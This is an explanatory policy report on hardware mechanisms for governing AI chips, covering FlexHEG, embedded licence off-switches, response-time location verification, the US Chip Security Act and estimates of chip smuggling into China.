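Receipts could also expose a known way around such limits, in which a developer trains a large "teacher" model and then uses its answers to train a smaller one that is officially below the threshold. Petrie and Aarne's counting method would attach the teacher's FLOP count to its answers, provided the answers never left the FlexHEG system.

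### A narrow alternative from one of FlexHEG's authors

If only one component checks a chip's licence, an attacker who defeats it unlocks the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of tiny licence checkers across the chip instead. Each controls a small but essential part of the chip, such as an addition circuit or a switch that sends data left or right.

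Each checker produces a random number, and the authority signs a licence for that number. The checker verifies the signature and lets its part of the chip run for a while longer. An old licence can't be reused because the number is new each time. The basic design stores only a public key on the chip, so an attacker has no secret to extract. To run the chip without a licence, the attacker would have to disable most of the checkers without damaging the circuits packed around them.

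Petrie mainly imagines defending against a secret project that has $1 billion and wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips, with resisting states as a more ambitious aim. Each checker needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* doubts that 40,000 is enough once designers add defences against power measurements and voltage attacks. But even checkers five times as large would use only 2.5% of the chip's transistors, so the objection doesn't rule out the idea.

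This off-switch is narrower than FlexHEG because it cannot tell whether a chip is training a model or forecasting the weather. It also has to be built into new chips with the designer's help, whereas technicians could fit some versions of FlexHEG to existing chips. Petrie suggests that later versions of the off-switch could authorise particular models or keep a signed record of the chip's work, which would make them more like FlexHEG.

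### Narrow and early, or flexible and later

Petrie designed narrow mechanisms both before and after the main FlexHEG report. FlexHEG's proponents and the advocates of narrow mechanisms therefore disagree mostly about what to build first.

The argument for starting with a single-function device is that it is easier to build and less can go wrong. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues for licensing and location checks in firmware. These checks need not be perfectly secure, because they would work alongside ordinary export controls to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. Petrie adds that an early firmware licence would make it easier to move to better hardware later, since regulators could keep the same file format and approval process.

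The argument for flexibility is that a narrow mechanism builds today's guess about the right rule into hardware that will last for years. Fixed sets, for example, made more sense when large training runs had to happen in one place. The signers of a FlexHEG could change its rules with an update. The device could also give a regulator more options than a licence, which can only let a chip run or cut it off.

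*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an outside assessment by the engineer Samar Ansari, sorts 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness. FlexHEG's verifiable claims, hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licences are all rated "requires R&D". Limits on networking built into the chip, which include the fixed set, are one level lower, at "speculative". Licensing that builds on the commercial security features of current chips is one level higher, at "near-term".

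By these ratings, a mechanism is closer to use if it relies on existing hardware, and a narrow scope alone isn't enough to make it so. The ratings are one person's reading of the published literature, much of it written by the people who proposed the mechanisms. Ansari would use existing performance counters for near-term domestic regulation and enclosed guarantee processors for international verification, even though the counters are the easiest option to tamper with.

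Ansari also argues that time is short. The United States and its allies can demand new features only while they control advanced chip production, and Ansari thinks the spread of chip factories and distributed training could end this leverage between 2032 and 2036. A programme that began in 2026 and took the 5.5 to 8 years implied by the CNAS figures would finish between 2031 and 2034. This favours releasing a firmware licence soon, but also starting work on FlexHEG's slower parts now.

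### The power to refuse a licence or rewrite a rule

A licence issuer could stop renewing licences for one company, newspaper or country while everyone else's chips kept running. Petrie and colleagues consider a common ruleset safer in this respect because it normally applies to every chip equally. However, the signers could still impose a bad rule on everyone.

A thief who copied the licensing key could unlock every chip, and an attacker who destroyed all copies of it would disable the chips permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and requiring several independent parties to cooperate to sign, although a disagreement among them could delay renewals.

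The verification-only form of FlexHEG avoids most of this. Petrie and colleagues argue that it would give states no new coercive power. A government could still order companies to hand over their receipts, and would probably do so more often if the evidence were reliable and easy to obtain.

FlexHEG's flexibility creates a risk that the narrow designs can avoid. If the signers can update a device, they may be able to turn a tool for voluntary proof into one for licensing or surveillance, and FlexHEG's proponents doubt that early versions could rule this out. A manufacturer that built a set of restrictions permanently into a chip's circuits could not correct a badly chosen limit, but its customers would know exactly what the restrictions were when they bought the chip.

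## What would US location-verification bills require, and how far is that from FlexHEG?

Location verification is closer to becoming US law than any other mechanism that governments might add to AI chips. It shows officials roughly where an exported chip is, but not what it is computing. A FlexHEG could perform the same check, but a basic version needs neither a guarantee processor nor a tamper-proof casing.

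### How a chip can prove where it is

The usual method measures how quickly a chip answers a message. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number to sign, as in ordinary attestation, and times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most:

10 ms × 200 km/ms = 2,000 km

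That distance covers the journey out and back, so the chip is at most about 1,000 km away.

Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur has bought the chip, and the server is in Singapore, about 300 km away. If the chip is in Kuala Lumpur, its reply over fibre will take at least 3 milliseconds. The Chinese island province of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore shows that the chip is not in Hainan, or in mainland China, which is farther away. A radio link is faster than fibre, at about 300 km per millisecond, but even over a perfect radio link, a chip that replied within 10 milliseconds could be no more than 1,500 km away.

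The result is only an upper limit on the chip's distance, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays. A chip can seem farther away by waiting before it replies, but it can't seem nearer, because it has to receive the random number before signing it. Waiting doesn't help a smuggler, who needs the chip to appear close to its approved destination. A relay in Kuala Lumpur that passes messages to a chip in China wouldn't help either, because the messages still have to make the longer trip.

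But if an attacker extracts the chip's secret key, an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur could sign the replies while the real chip runs in China.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from IAPS, recommends using response times rather than satellite positioning, which would be more precise but is easier to fake. The paper concludes that software alone could probably provide the check soon and fairly cheaply. It also recommends a central register of chips. A regulator needs one to compare a chip's location with where it is supposed to be.

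FlexHEG would improve on this because its enclosure would make the key much harder to extract, and its guarantee processor could report only that the chip was in an allowed area, without revealing which data centre. But the FlexHEG proposal itself says location checks do not need a full FlexHEG.

### The Chip Security Act, from 2025 to 2026

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act (S. 1705) in May 2025, and House members introduced a companion bill, H.R. 3447. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Senate bill would have required "chip security mechanisms" in high-performance AI chips before export. These could include regular check-ins with a server. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip.

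The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Rehman, a blogger who has no legal training but quotes the text at length, found that the committee had given the Commerce Department more time and more discretion:

| | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first security mechanisms | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Deadline for a rule on reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
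| Deadline for an assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |
| What follows the assessment | The department must require the mechanisms it finds appropriate | The department may require them, within 2 years |

If the March text became law in December 2026 and the department took all the time allowed, exporters would need a basic mechanism by December 2027. The assessment would be due in December 2028, and any stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until December 2030.

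The March text also defines a security mechanism broadly. It can be software, firmware, hardware or a "physical security mechanism", such as periodic audits at the buyer's site. Newsroom America lists the options as inspections, statements by the company, and location signals from the chips. The Commerce Department would choose among them, so it could carry out the act without any hardware-enabled mechanism.

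Rehman objects that the audits need only be "periodic". An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips beforehand, or display them and ship them off afterwards, as the smuggler with 2,400 chips in Malaysia did. Rehman would add random or very short-notice inspections, like those nuclear inspectors use.

The provision nearest to FlexHEG was the 2025 bill's study of further measures, which covered ways to prevent tampering and to check what a chip is computing. The March text keeps an assessment of "enhanced" mechanisms, but Rehman's comparison does not show whether the assessment still covers those two topics. Either way, because "shall" was changed to "may", the department could receive a favourable assessment of FlexHEG-like hardware and not act on it.

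The reporting rule still covers tampering. Companies would have to tell the department when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still in legitimate hands, including when there was evidence that someone had tried to disable or deceive the mechanism. This gives companies a reason to make tampering visible, but also a reason not to look too hard for it.

### Where the bill stands in December 2026

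The bill's supporters have attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that lawmakers wanted to add three export-control measures aimed at China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the other two. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips.

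On 3 December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker the package needed to approve it, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed. The final text was still to come on 4 December, so the deadlines in the March version could change again.

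The Chip Security Act now looks likely to become law in some form. Faisal writes that the current proposal would require "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that the negotiators have kept a choice of methods.

### What location checks can and cannot find

The case for the act depends on how much smuggling there is and how much of it a location check would catch. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied both questions in an October 2026 report, *Tracking AI Chips*. Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the report, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

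Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the world's leading AI supercomputers as of early 2026. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes. The chips in those schemes give a minimum, and researchers use statistical models to estimate the rest. The results depend heavily on what share of smuggling they assume went undetected. For example, if investigators knew of 50,000 smuggled chips, the true total would be 100,000 if half went undetected, but 500,000 if 90% did.

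Chips are also smuggled to countries other than China. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company within six months. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, has few people to investigate such shipments. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as so limited that stopping the smuggling has been almost impossible.

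CSET compared five ways of finding out where a chip is:

- inspectors visit the site
- the owner posts the chip to an inspector
- the owner shows the chip on video
- the owner tracks it with inventory software
- the chip's location is worked out from satellite signals, nearby networks or response times

CSET thinks a good method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only site inspections and response-time checks met all four conditions. Inventory software did not meet the security condition, which is a problem for a bill that might accept inventory monitoring instead of location tracking.

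CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that qualified. Response-time checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. Feldgoise still sees a use for inspectors, especially in following up suspicious results. CSET recommends that the bureau begin by accepting any method that meets the four conditions.

A location check would flag chips that are not where they should be, giving investigators leads, and would force smugglers to spend money on evading it. Feldgoise says that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. The simulation therefore supports using response times over inspections, but Congress cannot use it to estimate how many fewer chips would reach China.

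CSET also found serious limits. The best achievable accuracy is about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which relays the findings through another outlet. At the speed of light in fibre, an unexplained delay of a third of a millisecond produces an error that large. The check can therefore show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in.

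The check also can't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent chips in a foreign data centre over the internet, and every chip will correctly report that it is in an approved country. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes this one of its main objections. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company's local customers, or it might be in a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

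Officials are dealing with remote use through other rules. Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act would cover it, and the Commerce Department has issued its own rules on remote access. FlexHEG's receipts could prove that a customer had trained a model above some FLOP limit, but the cloud company would still have to identify the customer.

### Objections from industry and security critics

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Tech Policy Press also doubts that anyone could track chips in real time on a large scale, because the chips sit inside servers that may pass through several owners and intermediaries.

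Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, gives a different account. He says that when the proposed measures came up in private technical discussions, representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, responded "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America relays this from MIT Technology Review. The claim rests on Foster's word, because Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. The article may also be unreliable, because it refers to the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whom the company still listed as chief executive more than two weeks later.

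Nvidia's own conduct is better evidence that location checks are feasible. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia, the largest supplier, announced that it would require cloud start-ups outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence as a condition of sale. Fleet Intelligence lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits, and at the time it already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says that the tool uses server data and communication delays to check whether chips are where they should be.

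The association's criticism that the technology is "untested" is more convincing. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not said when the requirement begins, which chips it covers or what happens to a customer who refuses, and that no outsider has checked the company's figures. The tool's signed reports work only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, not on the older H100 and H200. A well-resourced attacker might also be able to make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. And 100,000 chips is less than a quarter of the number smugglers may have taken into China in two years.

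Security critics worry more about what else the location checks might allow than about whether they would work. Any new channel between a chip and an outside server gives hackers something to attack, and a list of where the world's AI chips are would be valuable to a spy or saboteur. Foreign buyers may also suspect that a tracking function required by the US government will later become a remote off-switch. If they buy Chinese chips instead, the United States loses the sales and the ability to check where the buyers' chips are.

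Supporters reply that a response-time check reveals very little. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, says it protects privacy and does not enable government surveillance. This fairly describes the basic check, in which the chip only signs a random number and the response time reveals only its approximate distance from the server. The claim is less reassuring for the act as a whole, because the Commerce Department could choose a more intrusive method.

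The fund also argues that location checks could increase US chip exports rather than reduce them. Without checks, it says, officials must either restrict sales widely, which pushes buyers towards Chinese products, or approve sales and accept that many chips will be diverted. The worry about an off-switch is harder to dismiss, since Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. A chip would have to pass a licence check before it could connect. This would be a form of enforcement, similar to the operating licence in the CNAS report.

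### Could the bills lead to FlexHEG?

Chip companies have little reason to pay for FlexHEG unless a government rewards or compels them. In their April 2025 report, Petrie and colleagues suggested a path to adoption that relied on the AI Diffusion Framework, a US export rule from January 2025. The rule let close allies buy AI chips almost freely, limited the number that most other countries could import, and largely barred sales to China and other states under arms embargoes.

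With limits like these, a government can offer a larger allowance to buyers whose chips carry stronger guarantees, which gives manufacturers a commercial reason to build such chips. But the US government moved to rescind the framework in May 2025, a month after the FlexHEG report came out.

The Chip Security Act could replace some of that pressure. It would apply to advanced chips exported to any foreign country, so companies could not avoid it by choosing which foreign markets to sell to. If the Commerce Department chose location signals, manufacturers would have to give each chip a reliable identity and protect its key, both of which a FlexHEG also needs. The reporting rule would add a reason to detect tampering.

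However, the act only sets a minimum, so it gives a company that can comply through audits or software no reason to add a guarantee processor. The framework's limits could have let companies sell more chips each time they improved security. To recreate that incentive, the Commerce Department would have to relax other controls for better-protected chips, as CNAS proposed in 2024. It could do this for buyers in Malaysia, for example, but an 18-month ban on Blackwell-class sales to China would leave it with little to offer Chinese buyers.

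The act also covers only chips that go abroad. This makes sense for catching smugglers, but not for the agreements between rival states that FlexHEG is meant to support, in which China would also want proof about data centres in the United States. Requiring trackers only on exported chips may even make such an agreement harder to reach, by leading other governments to see hardware mechanisms as American surveillance.

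If manufacturers started work only when stronger mechanisms became compulsory in December 2030, Petrie and Aarne's estimates imply that integrated FlexHEGs would not replace ordinary chips before 2034.

The act's most useful contribution to FlexHEG may be a register of exported chips, since inspectors who relied on FlexHEG would need a similar one. The March text would allow the Commerce Department to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants this to be compulsory, partly because the records could later help verify a treaty.
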